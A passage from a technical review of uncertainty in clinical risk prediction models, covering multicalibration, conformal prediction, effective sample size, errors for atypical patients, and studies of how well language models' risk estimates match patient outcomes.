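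Other features of the study work in the opposite direction. Every model used the same six predictors, whereas the disagreements Stern described came from changing the predictors. The researchers had retrospective records from only three hospitals, and they think they probably underestimated the total uncertainty. In samples of 400 real patients, the average range was 0.46, the same as in the synthetic data. Even a range of 0.11, from sensible variations of one method, is large for a patient near the 10% threshold.

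### The case for using such models anyway

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model whose estimates for one patient vary this much is still worth using if decisions based on it improve results across a population. They also argue that two models can be equally useful even when a particular patient would be treated under one and not the other.

Stern's six patients show how this is possible. With any of the nine methods, a doctor who treats the high-risk group reaches two of the three people who will have the event. Treating three patients at random would reach 1.5 on average. All nine methods therefore beat chance by the same amount, but they choose different people.

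This reply is convincing for a hospital or health service deciding whether to adopt a model, but less helpful to a patient who learns that an equally good model gives the opposite advice. Stern shares this concern, concluding that the disagreements weaken the case for using the estimates in individual care but not for allocating resources by risk. The positions are closer in practice, because Barreñada and colleagues also want doctors to discuss the uncertainty with patients and let the models inform decisions without dictating them. They think this conversation can be personalised even though the risk estimate never truly is.

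In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers quantify the uncertainty of each risk estimate. One of their examples is CRASH, an online calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%. Members of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, said they wanted doctors to include such intervals in their explanations. One recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been.

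This kind of interval usually reflects only estimation uncertainty. In the ovarian study with 10,000 training patients, estimation uncertainty was about a tenth of the total spread. A narrow interval can therefore make an estimate look much more certain than it is, especially when the model was trained on a very large dataset.

### Calibration for many named groups

Computer scientists have tried to make guarantees more relevant to individuals by having them cover many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group on a list. The groups can overlap, so a list might include women, people over 70 and people with diabetes. The paper proves that such a model exists for any list of sufficiently large groups, and that it needs to be only slightly more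 complex than the description of the groups.

A developer can calibrate a model for a list of groups by correcting it repeatedly. A program searches for a listed group and a level of predicted risk where the average prediction differs from the event rate by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions to remove the difference, then searches again. Each shift lowers the model's average squared error by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end. In the blood-test example, if people with positive tests are a listed group, the program will raise their prediction from 10% to 55%.

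The promise covers only groups on the list. Suppose a model predicts 10% for everyone in a population made up of four equal parts:

| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 15% | 5% |
| 70 or under | 5% | 15% |

The model is correct on average for older people, younger people, people with diabetes and people without it. Yet it is wrong by five percentage points in each of the four combinations of age group and diabetes status. Adding these combinations to the list of groups to check would fix this, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of combinations, until the groups are too small to check.

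### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, gives each person a range of possible outcomes, with a guarantee about how often such ranges contain the true outcome. The developer sets the width of the ranges by measuring the model's errors on patients whose data were not used to train it.

Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The developer applies it to 99 new patients, records how far each prediction missed, and sorts the misses from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the rule takes the miss at this position in the list:

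position = 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95

If the 95th smallest miss is 6 mmHg, every future patient gets the model's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg. As long as future patients come from the same population as these 99, the range will contain the true result at least 95% of the time on average. This holds however poor the model is, but a poor model will have larger misses and so wider ranges.

A guarantee that predicted ranges will be right 95% of the time is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's ranges could meet this guarantee and never be right for patients under 25, if those patients were 5% of the total and the ranges were always right for everyone else.

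*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die or survive. The method returns "death", "survival", both or neither, and the target was for its answer to include the true outcome for 90% of patients across US hospitals. With one of the models, the answer included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method can come close to its target by returning "survival" almost every time.

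When the researchers calibrated separately by outcome and level of predicted risk, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%. But the method then predicted "death or survival" for 63.7% of patients, which gave their doctors no information.

The high-risk group can also have the weakest protection in ordinary screening. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports coverage of about 99% at ages 18 to 39 but 82% at 60 and over, against a target of 90%. Calibrating each age and sex group separately brought every group to 90%. In the oldest group, the share of people referred to a clinician because the method could not classify them rose from 59% to 71%.

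Coverage is harder to restore in small groups. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the cutoff for 95% coverage lies beyond the largest calibration error, so the predicted range has to include every possible value. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, calibrating each group separately restored coverage for most high-risk groups, but the rarest, with fewer than 20 calibration patients, remained below the target.

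### Why no method can promise this for every individual

A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, but mathematicians have proved that no method can give a useful one without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate this result from earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method is guaranteed to produce ranges that contain the true outcome 95% of the time at every combination of predictor values, whatever the true relationship between predictors and outcomes. If the predictors are continuous, as age and blood pressure are, those ranges must be infinitely wide on average.

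No earlier patient has exactly the same characteristics as the new one. Without an assumption about how outcomes vary, we can't conclude anything certain about the new patient from the results of similar patients. A method that must be safe in every conceivable case therefore can't rule out any possible outcome.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker promise, of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. There is a simple way to keep it. If a method misses only 0.5% of the whole population, then even if all its misses fall in one such group, it misses at most 5% of that group:

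0.5% / 10% = 5%

But ranges with 99.5% coverage are usually far too wide to be useful. The researchers proved that no method can do essentially better. The difficulty comes from promising coverage for every conceivable group, including groups of people who have nothing in common.

A developer can obtain useful guarantees by restricting the list, for example to groups of patients who resemble one another. The developer can also assume that risk changes smoothly, so that people with similar values have similar outcomes. Clinical prediction models rely on something like this assumption, and it is often reasonable. It is least safe when the records of two similar-looking people omit an important difference between them, as with the two men whose hospital histories differed only in where they had been treated.

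### When the mix of outcomes changes

All these guarantees also assume that future patients resemble those in the calibration data. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, tested what happens when one part of that assumption fails. They studied when a hospital could use a compressed language model, which needs less memory, in place of the full version. The models had to accept or reject medical terms and answers extracted from patient summaries. The compressed model made a decision only when it favoured one option by a large enough margin, and passed other cases to the full model. They set this margin using 1,250 decisions, so that the two versions would disagree on at most 5% of the cases the compressed model handled.

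They compared two forms of the guarantee across 11 models, one with a single margin for all decisions and one with separate margins for accepting and rejecting. They then varied the share of rejections from 5% to 50% while keeping the margins fixed.

| | Highest disagreement among the 11 models | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One margin for all decisions | 5.7% to 9.5% | 3.1% to 3.7% |
| Separate margins for each decision | 2.7% to 3.9% | 1.8% to 2.1% |

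With a single margin, at least one model broke the 5% limit at every mix, although the average model stayed within it. One model disagreed on few acceptances but many rejections, so its error rate rose as rejections became more common. Separate margins for acceptances and rejections kept every model below the limit, because if disagreement is at most 5% in each group, it is at most 5% in any mixture of the two.

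With the separate guarantee, the researchers could not find a safe margin for rejections for three of the models, including the one that had reached 9.5%, so the full model had to make all the rejections in those cases. The test measured agreement between two versions of a model, so it provides no evidence that either was right about the patient.

Separate margins work only if the behaviour within each type of decision stays the same. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested image classifiers after the images and categories changed. Calibrating separately for each category on the original data did not restore coverage for the worst categories. Calibrating on labelled examples from the new setting improved it, but this required many labels and made the answers less specific.

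## Calibration errors to expect for unusual individuals

A personal risk estimate is most useful to someone who differs from the average patient. A typical patient loses little by relying on the overall event rate, because their own risk is close to it. A patient with a rare and dangerous feature may have a risk several times higher than the overall rate, and a model that takes the feature into account can correct this large error. But the development data contain few such patients, so their estimates tend to be the least certain.

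*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring this with the effective sample size, n*, which is the number of similar people that a prediction for one person is effectively based on.

### Deriving the effective sample size

The derivation is simplest for a linear model, which predicts a quantity such as blood pressure. Developers who repeated their study with new patients from the same population would get slightly different coefficients each time, and so a different prediction for the same person. The variance of that prediction is

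σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x

Here x lists the person's predictor values, with a 1 in front for the intercept, and X is a table with one such row for each person in the development data. σ² is the variance of the outcome among people with identical predictor values.

Now suppose that someone ignores the model, finds n* people with exactly this person's values and averages their outcomes. The variance of that average is σ²/n*. The effective sample size is the value of n* that makes the two methods equally uncertain:

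σ²/n* = σ² x′(X′X)⁻¹x

n* = 1 / (x′(X′X)⁻¹x)

Because σ² cancels, n* in a linear model depends only on how the person's characteristics compare with those in the development data.

Thomassen and colleagues applied the idea to 1,214 heart-attack patients from two regions of the GUSTO-I trial. Only 28 of them arrived in shock, a state in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's organs. If shock is the only predictor, X′X is the matrix with rows (1214, 28) and (28, 28), and a patient in shock has x = (1, 1). The formula then gives

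x′(X′X)⁻¹x = 1186 / (28 × 1186) = 1/28

n* is 28 for a patient in shock and 1,186 for a patient without shock. When age was added to the model, n* for the patients in shock ranged from 25.2 to 28.0.

Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of death for one of them. An approximate 95% interval is

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 28) = 0.40 ± 0.18

The patient's risk could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 58%. If the same prediction rested on all 1,214 patients, the margin of error would be about 3 points. It would be true but very misleading for a doctor to tell this patient that the estimate came from a study of 1,214 people.

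### More predictors, fewer similar people

In the development data, the harmonic mean of n* equals the number of patients divided by the number of coefficients, so adding coefficients lowers it. Thomassen and colleagues fitted two published models to the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. The harmonic mean was about 1,770 for the model with 13 coefficients and about 790 for the one with 29. Despite these high averages, n* was below 30 for five patients in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

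Removing a rare predictor raises n*, but this doesn't make the prediction better. A linear model that uses only age gives a patient of average age an n* of 1,214, whether or not they are in shock. That estimate is precise for heart-attack patients of that age in general, nearly all of whom were not in shock. Adding shock as a predictor raised n* slightly for most patients without shock and lowered it dramatically for those with it. The estimates for patients in shock became less certain but probably much closer to the truth.

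Effective sample size is defined on the assumption that the model is correct, so it measures only estimation uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues found that estimation uncertainty was a small part of the total uncertainty once the sample was large.

### Why extreme predictions look certain

A logistic model predicts a probability, so its formula has an extra term. The variance of the predicted log-odds is x′Cov(β̂)x, where Cov(β̂) holds the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about p̂(1 − p̂) times as much, so the variance of the predicted risk is approximately

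x′Cov(β̂)x × [p̂(1 − p̂)]²

The average of n* yes-or-no outcomes has a variance of p̂(1 − p̂)/n*. Setting the two equal gives

n* ≈ 1 / (x′Cov(β̂)x × p̂(1 − p̂))

For the 28 patients in shock, this version gave values from 22.1 to 55.7.

The problem is the term p̂(1 − p̂), which shrinks towards zero as the predicted risk approaches 0 or 1. In an invented example, the average patient has a risk of 10%, and each step away from the average on some blood test adds 2 to the log-odds. The estimates of the intercept and the coefficient are independent, and each has a standard error of 0.1.

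| Steps above average | Predicted risk | Standard error of the log-odds | n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.10 | 1,110 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.14 | 202 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.22 | 164 |
| 3 | 97.8% | 0.32 | 467 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.41 | 1,950 |

The patient four steps above average may be unlike anyone in the development data, yet judging by n*, this prediction appears to rest on more people than the average patient's does. If the relationship continues in a straight line on the log-odds scale, the high n* is justified, because nearly everyone that far above average will have the event. But if the risk levels off at 90%, the model overestimates it by almost ten percentage points, and its 95% interval of 99.3% to 99.9% does not include the true risk.

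Something similar happened in the GUSTO-I data. Young patients had predicted risks so close to zero that n* was higher for some of them than for patients of average age, and in places it exceeded the 1,214 people in the sample. The standard error of the log-odds gives a better warning, because it keeps growing with distance from the average. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives a formula for a person's 95% interval that starts on this scale:

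log-odds ± 1.96 × √variance of the log-odds

Converting the ends of the interval to probabilities brings them closer together again near 0 and 1, so a tester checking for extrapolation should measure the interval's width before the conversion.

### Effective sample size in machine-learning models

The matrix formulas apply only to regression models. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, a Viewpoint article in The Lancet Digital Health, extended the measure to any model that outputs a risk:

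n* = p̂(1 − p̂) / variance of p̂

To estimate the variance, developers use the fitted model to generate new random outcomes for the original patients, retrain the model on these outcomes, and repeat this 200 times. The variance of one patient's 200 predictions goes into the formula. Developers can distribute all 200 models with the main one, so a hospital can calculate n* for a new patient without seeing the original data.

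The researchers trained five types of model on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I, using the same candidate predictors:

| Model | Median n* | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

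Ordinary validation would not have revealed these differences. In the 17,796 patients from other countries, the c-statistics were 0.82 or 0.83, and the calibration slopes were between 0.96 and 1.04. But for a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points if n* is 2,532 and 15 points if it is 4.

The random forest's figure needs some caution because the researchers used default settings to save computing time, and tuning might have made the forest more stable. The logistic regression's maximum of 63,125 is almost three times the number of patients, and values above 23,034 occurred only at extremely low predicted risks. The elastic net's lowest value was higher than the logistic regression's, probably because its penalty pulls coefficients towards zero. The penalty makes predictions more stable but can also make them wrong for people with a rare feature.

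*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes the same contrast in a smaller sample of 456 people. The calibration curves looked quite stable, but the uncertainty in some individuals' risks covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

Averaging over retrained versions of a model can also change a person's estimated risk. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gave him a risk of 5.1%, but the average over retrained versions was 4.7%, which would lead him to decline the biopsy. Such reversals are most likely when a person's estimated risk is near their threshold and the uncertainty around it is lopsided.

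### Do atypical cases get overconfident predictions?

Effective sample size measures how uncertain a prediction is but not whether it is likely to be too high or too low. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023), a study of classifiers, suggests that a model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, is more exaggerated for atypical inputs. The researchers scored each input by how improbable it was given the training data, so a photograph of a dog unlike the other dogs got a high score for atypicality. Among inputs given similar confidence, the more atypical ones had less accurate answers.

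They found the pattern in image classifiers, in a text classifier and in Alpaca 7B, the only language model they tested and a very weak one by current standards. They also proved a version of it for logistic regression. When the predictors are normally distributed and the model has the right form but is fitted to a limited sample, average overconfidence increases with distance from the centre of the data, especially in smaller samples. This happens because errors in the coefficients are multiplied by the person's predictor values, which are larger for unusual people. The proof doesn't cover errors caused by a missing predictor or a different baseline risk.

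They adjusted confidence according to how atypical each input was. In a test on photographs of skin conditions, this improved accuracy and calibration across skin tones without using skin-tone labels. Its calibration error in the worst-served group was 0.072, close to the 0.062 that two other methods achieved in their best-served group.

A follow-up in medicine, *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration* (2024), had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini rate how typical each case or symptom was, and used the ratings to correct the models' confidence. This can work only if a model recognises that a case is unusual.

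*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as extra fingers or two kidneys fused into one. Average accuracy fell from 71% on the typical images to 28% on the rare ones. GPT-5, the most accurate model on the rare images, fell from 80% to 44%, while three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%. Depending on the model, between 41% and 95% of errors were the answer that would be right for typical anatomy. The models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases with a single fused one.

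The study did not measure probabilities, but it let the models answer "Unsure". They did so for 3.1% of typical images and 2.5% of rare ones, even though they usually got the rare ones wrong. Larger models in one family did barely better on rare anatomy than small ones (25.9% against 25.0%). Mentioning possible rare variants in the prompt raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for most models and lowered it by 6 for one. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) argues that every language model will have this problem to some degree, because it generates the most probable continuation of a text, but the paper does not measure how large the problem is.

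Studies of language models' confidence published in 2026 give less uniform results. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups of similar questions on which a model's confidence was too high or too low. They tested 12 language models on four benchmarks and found that some were miscalibrated in much the same direction on all kinds of question. Others were overconfident on some kinds and underconfident on others, so the errors cancelled and the overall calibration curve looked good.

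The method estimates the error for one question by averaging the errors on similar questions. The variance of that average shrinks with more similar questions, so the correction is least reliable for the rarest kinds of question, as with n*.

Small tests of calibration can mislead. In most conditions of *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model was always right but its average confidence was 75% to 85%, so it was underconfident. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't establish it, because a model that was right 73% of the time would get four or fewer right in about 7% of such sets of nine trials. The result is a good reason to test more cases of this kind.

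A reasonable first guess is therefore that an estimate for an unusual person is overconfident, but reducing confidence by the same amount for every unusual person would make some estimates worse.

### Similar and dissimilar heart-valve patients

An external validation mixes patients who resemble the development data with patients who do not. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) separates the two groups using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on the development patients and reconstructs unfamiliar patients badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a score for how unusual someone is. Other hospitals can use the trained network without seeing the original records.

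They tested this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had a new heart valve inserted through a catheter. Of these patients, 3.3% died within 30 days. They developed a logistic regression on data from four of the hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test site. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise).

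At hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5, the error was higher than in internal validation, which would usually count against the model. The researchers then gave more weight to external patients who resembled the development patients. The gap shrank or disappeared for hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so most of it came from differences between the two groups of patients. It remained for hospital 5, where the weighted death rate was 2.8%, against 3.4% at the development hospitals. Patients at hospital 5 probably had a lower baseline risk than patients with similar recorded characteristics at the development hospitals.

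At hospital 2, by contrast, the overall result gave no cause for concern, but the model did markedly worse for dissimilar patients, as it did at every hospital. At hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar, then jumped in the most dissimilar tenth. A hospital could withhold predictions for those patients, but this would leave the most unusual people without an estimate.

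The Brier score somewhat overstates the evidence that predictions were worse for dissimilar patients, who may simply have been sicker. The score rises with the event rate even when every prediction is correct. If everyone in a group has a 3% risk and the model predicts 3%, the score is 0.029, and at a correctly predicted risk of 8%, it is 0.074. AUC also differed between the similar and dissimilar groups, which a higher event rate alone would not produce. These measures show which patients are likely to get poor predictions, but not whether their predicted risks are too high or too low.

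### Five errors and the signs that reveal them

An unusual person can get a wrong estimate for several reasons, and whether it is too high or too low depends on the reason. In the table, "measured" means researchers have observed the error in real patients or in a model's output, and "inferred" means the error follows from how models work.

| Error | Cause | Direction | Sign that would reveal it | Evidence |
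|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's baseline applied to a rare group | Too few members in the data, or no predictor for the group | Towards the majority's risk | O:E ratio far from 1 within the group | Measured |
| Estimate pulled to the average | The record lacks the fact that sets the person apart | Too low if the person's risk is high, too high if it is low | O:E ratios on opposite sides of 1 once a tester collects the fact | Inferred |
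| Overextreme estimate | The model extrapolates from noisy coefficients or continues a trend too far | High risks too high, low risks too low | Calibration slope below 1 among dissimilar people | Measured |
| False certainty at the extremes | The interval narrows as the predicted risk nears 0 or 1 | Interval too narrow | n* larger than the development sample, or a large standard error of the log-odds | High n* measured, harm inferred |
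| Interaction never seen | The model combines effects learned from different people | Either | O:E ratio near 1 for each condition alone but not for both together | Inferred |

Doctors already allow for the majority's baseline when they estimate the risk of heart disease. The reference site Primary Care Notebook warns them that risk tools may underestimate risk for people treated for HIV, people with severe mental illness and people with autoimmune disorders. The Framingham model's errors, described earlier, included both overestimates and underestimates.

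Including a predictor for the group doesn't always solve this. Suppose that 40% of the patients in shock died, compared with 5.5% of the others. A penalised regression that halved the coefficient for shock would give a patient in shock a risk of about 16%. Developers use such penalties because they improve predictions on average, but they are likely to shrink a coefficient based on 28 people.

A missing fact causes larger prediction errors for rare patients than for others. With the same figures, a model that leaves out shock would predict about 6.3% for a typical patient. That is less than one percentage point too high for the 1,186 patients who were not in shock, and about 34 points too low for the 28 who were. The average prediction would still be exactly right, so a tester could not detect the error without knowing who was in shock. Sparse medical records make this error more likely.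 A model should at least be less confident when a fact is missing, but *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that language models answering clinical questions often stay highly confident when relevant information is absent.

Regression models usually predict risks that are too extreme when they extrapolate, as the eight-predictor heart-attack model did at high risks. Decision trees can make the opposite error, because they give everyone beyond the last split the same estimate. In the Lancet Digital Health study, the random forest's predictions were slightly too low for patients with above-average risk, with a calibration slope of 1.04, although the interval of 0.99 to 1.10 includes the ideal value of 1.

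False certainty is hard to detect because wrong predictions near 0% or 100% lead to few unexpected outcomes. If a model gives 1,000 unusual people a risk of 0.1% and their real risk is 0.3%, a tester should expect three events instead of one. But three or more events would occur about 8% of the time even if the model were right. The tester would need several thousand such people to be confident that the model was wrong, and unusual people are scarce by definition.

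The same scarcity makes calibration tests of whole groups imprecise. Among 28 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the number of deaths would usually fall between 6 and 16, giving an O:E ratio of about 0.5 to 1.5, even if the predicted risk is correct.

Errors from missing interactions are the hardest to measure. Suppose two diseases each affect 1% of people, independently of each other. In a development sample of 23,034, about 230 people have each disease, but only two or three have both. A model without an interaction term estimates the two effects separately and adds them on the log-odds scale. If the starting odds are 0.05 and each disease triples them, the model predicts odds of 0.45 for a person with both, a risk of 31%. If the second disease adds nothing once the first is present, the real risk is 13%. If having both diseases doubles the odds beyond their separate effects, the real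 risk is 47%.

The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. For a linear model with these two predictors, n* for a person with both diseases is 23,034/199, or about 116, although only two or three people in the data resemble that person. n* is this high because the model assumes that the effects of the two diseases add up, so people with only one of them also count. Adding an interaction term would lower n* to two or three, which is accurate but leaves almost no data to base a prediction on. Riley and colleagues expect less certain estimates for people with rare combinations of predictor values, but a model without the interaction term can leave out most of that uncertainty.

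## How language models estimate and describe a person's risk

To compare a chat assistant's risk estimates with patient outcomes, a tester first needs a number from the underlying language model. Researchers get one in four main ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

### Four ways to get a probability

The most obvious way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask for a percentage. The model generates this number as text, so it probably reflects how people write numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models' stated confidence in their answers was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of five. A model that followed the same pattern when estimating risk would rarely give a patient a figure such as 0.9%.

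A tester can instead ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability of the answer token. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model works with, and the model calculates a score ℓ for every token that could come next. The scores for the two answers give

p(yes) = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no))

A model's p(yes) is the probability that it will write "yes" rather than "no". This need not match how often similar patients have the event. For a patient with a 10% risk of dying, "no" is the better answer, and a model that reliably gives the better answer has a p(yes) near 0. For a patient with a 60% risk, its p(yes) is near 1. A model can therefore answer such questions as well as possible and still give probabilities that are far too extreme.

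Sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities approximate these counts, so the two methods measure much the same thing when a model answers immediately. Sampling also works when the provider does not reveal token probabilities. But ten samples can only give multiples of 10%, so the estimate for a patient with a 2% risk will be either 0% or at least 10%.

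The last method, and the only one of the four that learns from real outcomes, is to train a prediction layer. A language model represents the text of a record as a long list of numbers, and a tester can fit a regression from those numbers to the outcomes of past patients. The result is a clinical prediction model with unusual predictors, so it can overfit and perform worse under distribution shift like any other. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained such layers on textbook-style questions to detect whether a model's medical answers were correct. Their AUC fell by an average of 0.095 on other styles of writing, and it fell most on clinical notes.

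### Tests against what happened to patients

Language models estimated risk poorly in early tests. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients at one US medical centre. The percentages the models stated and their token probabilities both ranked patients no better than chance (average AUC 0.51 and 0.50). The token probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. A prediction layer did much better and nearly matched a conventional model for sepsis.

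GPT-4 ranked patients slightly better than chance in Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. Its AUC was 0.63 for predicting discharge at one hospital and 0.60 for predicting transfer to intensive care at another, while models trained on each hospital's own data reached 0.85 and 0.89. GPT-4's Brier scores were 0.25 and 0.22, while predicting a 50% risk for every patient would have scored 0.25.

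By 2026 some language models ranked patients well but gave wrong probabilities. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, adapted an open model with nine billion parameters and took predictions from its token probabilities. The model predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of a stay with an AUC of 0.926, about as well as a conventional model trained on local patients (0.902). But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died, which gives an O:E ratio of 0.08.

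The same model was well calibrated on medical exam questions, where its confidence was typically within three to six percentage points of its accuracy. This is weak evidence about its calibration on patients, because exam questions always have one right answer among four or five options, whereas the death rate depends on the hospital and the patients it admits.

Lee and colleagues then recalibrated the model with an intercept and a slope, which reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across bands of predictions) from 0.286 to 0.007. With only 50 local patients, the error was about 0.03. This is weak evidence that the recalibration worked, because a model that predicted no deaths at all would have had an error of 0.026, and a sample of 50 patients would usually contain only one or two deaths.

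The wording of the question can also change a model's predictions. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether they would survive for 90 days. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording and 36% with another, while 16% actually died. It ranked patients well with both wordings, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.86.

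Adding five other patients' notes and outcomes to the prompt lowered the share predicted to die to 18%. This appeared to improve calibration but made the ranking worse, and the model's answers shifted with the number of deaths among the examples, even when the researchers chose the examples at random. A prediction layer trained on 8,126 records raised the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.87. The model's answer already contained most of the information for ranking but lacked a scale tied to real event rates. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), replacing one open model with another as the final decision-maker raised the share of patients predicted to die by 30 percentage points.

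Written reasoning can make token probabilities almost useless as estimates of risk. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on 3,228 intensive-care patients. When it answered immediately, its confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. When it reasoned first, its confidence was never below 99.98%. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer then repeated. Sampling ten answers per patient restored some variation, but the calibration error was still 0.236, and 0.583 for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Asking the models to weigh the evidence for both outcomes helped only slightly.

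The most recent commercial model in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) asked it to predict survival for patients with five types of cancer, using written descriptions from two separate US collections of records. Its average error was often close to that of conventional models trained on the same data, such as 5.5 years against their 6.6 for prostate cancer in one collection. But it ranked patients less accurately than the conventional models for every cancer in both collections, and it underestimated survival more over longer periods. A patient who asks how long they have to live could therefore get an answer that is too pessimistic.

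The paper's results section reports that the model failed a formal calibration test for every cancer in both collections, but its discussion contradicts this by describing two of the ten results as well calibrated. Neither this paper nor the other studies above give calibration intercepts or slopes. Of these studies, only this one applied the same task to patients from separate health systems. The patients in the tests by Lee, Zhan, Jang and their colleagues all came from one Boston hospital.

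### Training on the outcomes of similar patients

A developer who can retrain a language model can build event rates into it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, first trained clinical language models, such as BioGPT, to predict outcomes from hospital notes. For each patient they then found the K patients in the training data whose notes had the most similar internal representations, and calculated the event rate in that neighbourhood:

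q = (1/K) Σ yⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 if neighbour j had the event and 0 otherwise. The training pulls a patient's prediction towards both their own outcome, y, and the neighbourhood rate, q. Leaving aside any extra weight on rare outcomes, this is the same as training on a blended target:

target = (y + w × q) / (1 + w)

The neighbours are a reference class that the model chooses by the similarity of patients' notes. Their outcomes get a larger weight, w, when those outcomes are mixed. If w is 0.5 and a quarter of the neighbours died, the training target is about 8% for a patient who survived and 75% for one who died, instead of 0% and 100%. A separate part of the training penalises confident mistakes.

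For death within seven days of discharge, the method lowered BioGPT's Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015 and raised its c-statistic from 0.85 to 0.89. But only 0.88% of these patients died, so predicting 0.88% for everyone would give a better Brier score, about 0.009. The method's probabilities were therefore poor. They were probably too high, because the training gave extra weight to rare outcomes. The heart-function model described earlier overestimated risk for a similar reason.

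The researchers did not test the method at a second hospital. Neighbourhood rates from one hospital reflect that hospital's baseline risk, so a model trained this way could give estimates that are too high or too low elsewhere, even if it found suitable neighbours.

### A language model as the interface

In another design, a conventional model calculates the probability. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes such a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads a note and fills in a fixed list of facts, such as temperature, white-cell count and the appendix's diameter on ultrasound. A program then deletes impossible values, such as a temperature above 42°C, and XGBoost, a tree-based model, calculates the risk.

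The researchers trained XGBoost on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. They tested the whole system on 202 other children from there and on 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf:

| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Children with appendicitis | 43% | 76% |
| c-statistic | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Calibration intercept | −2.94 | −0.06 |
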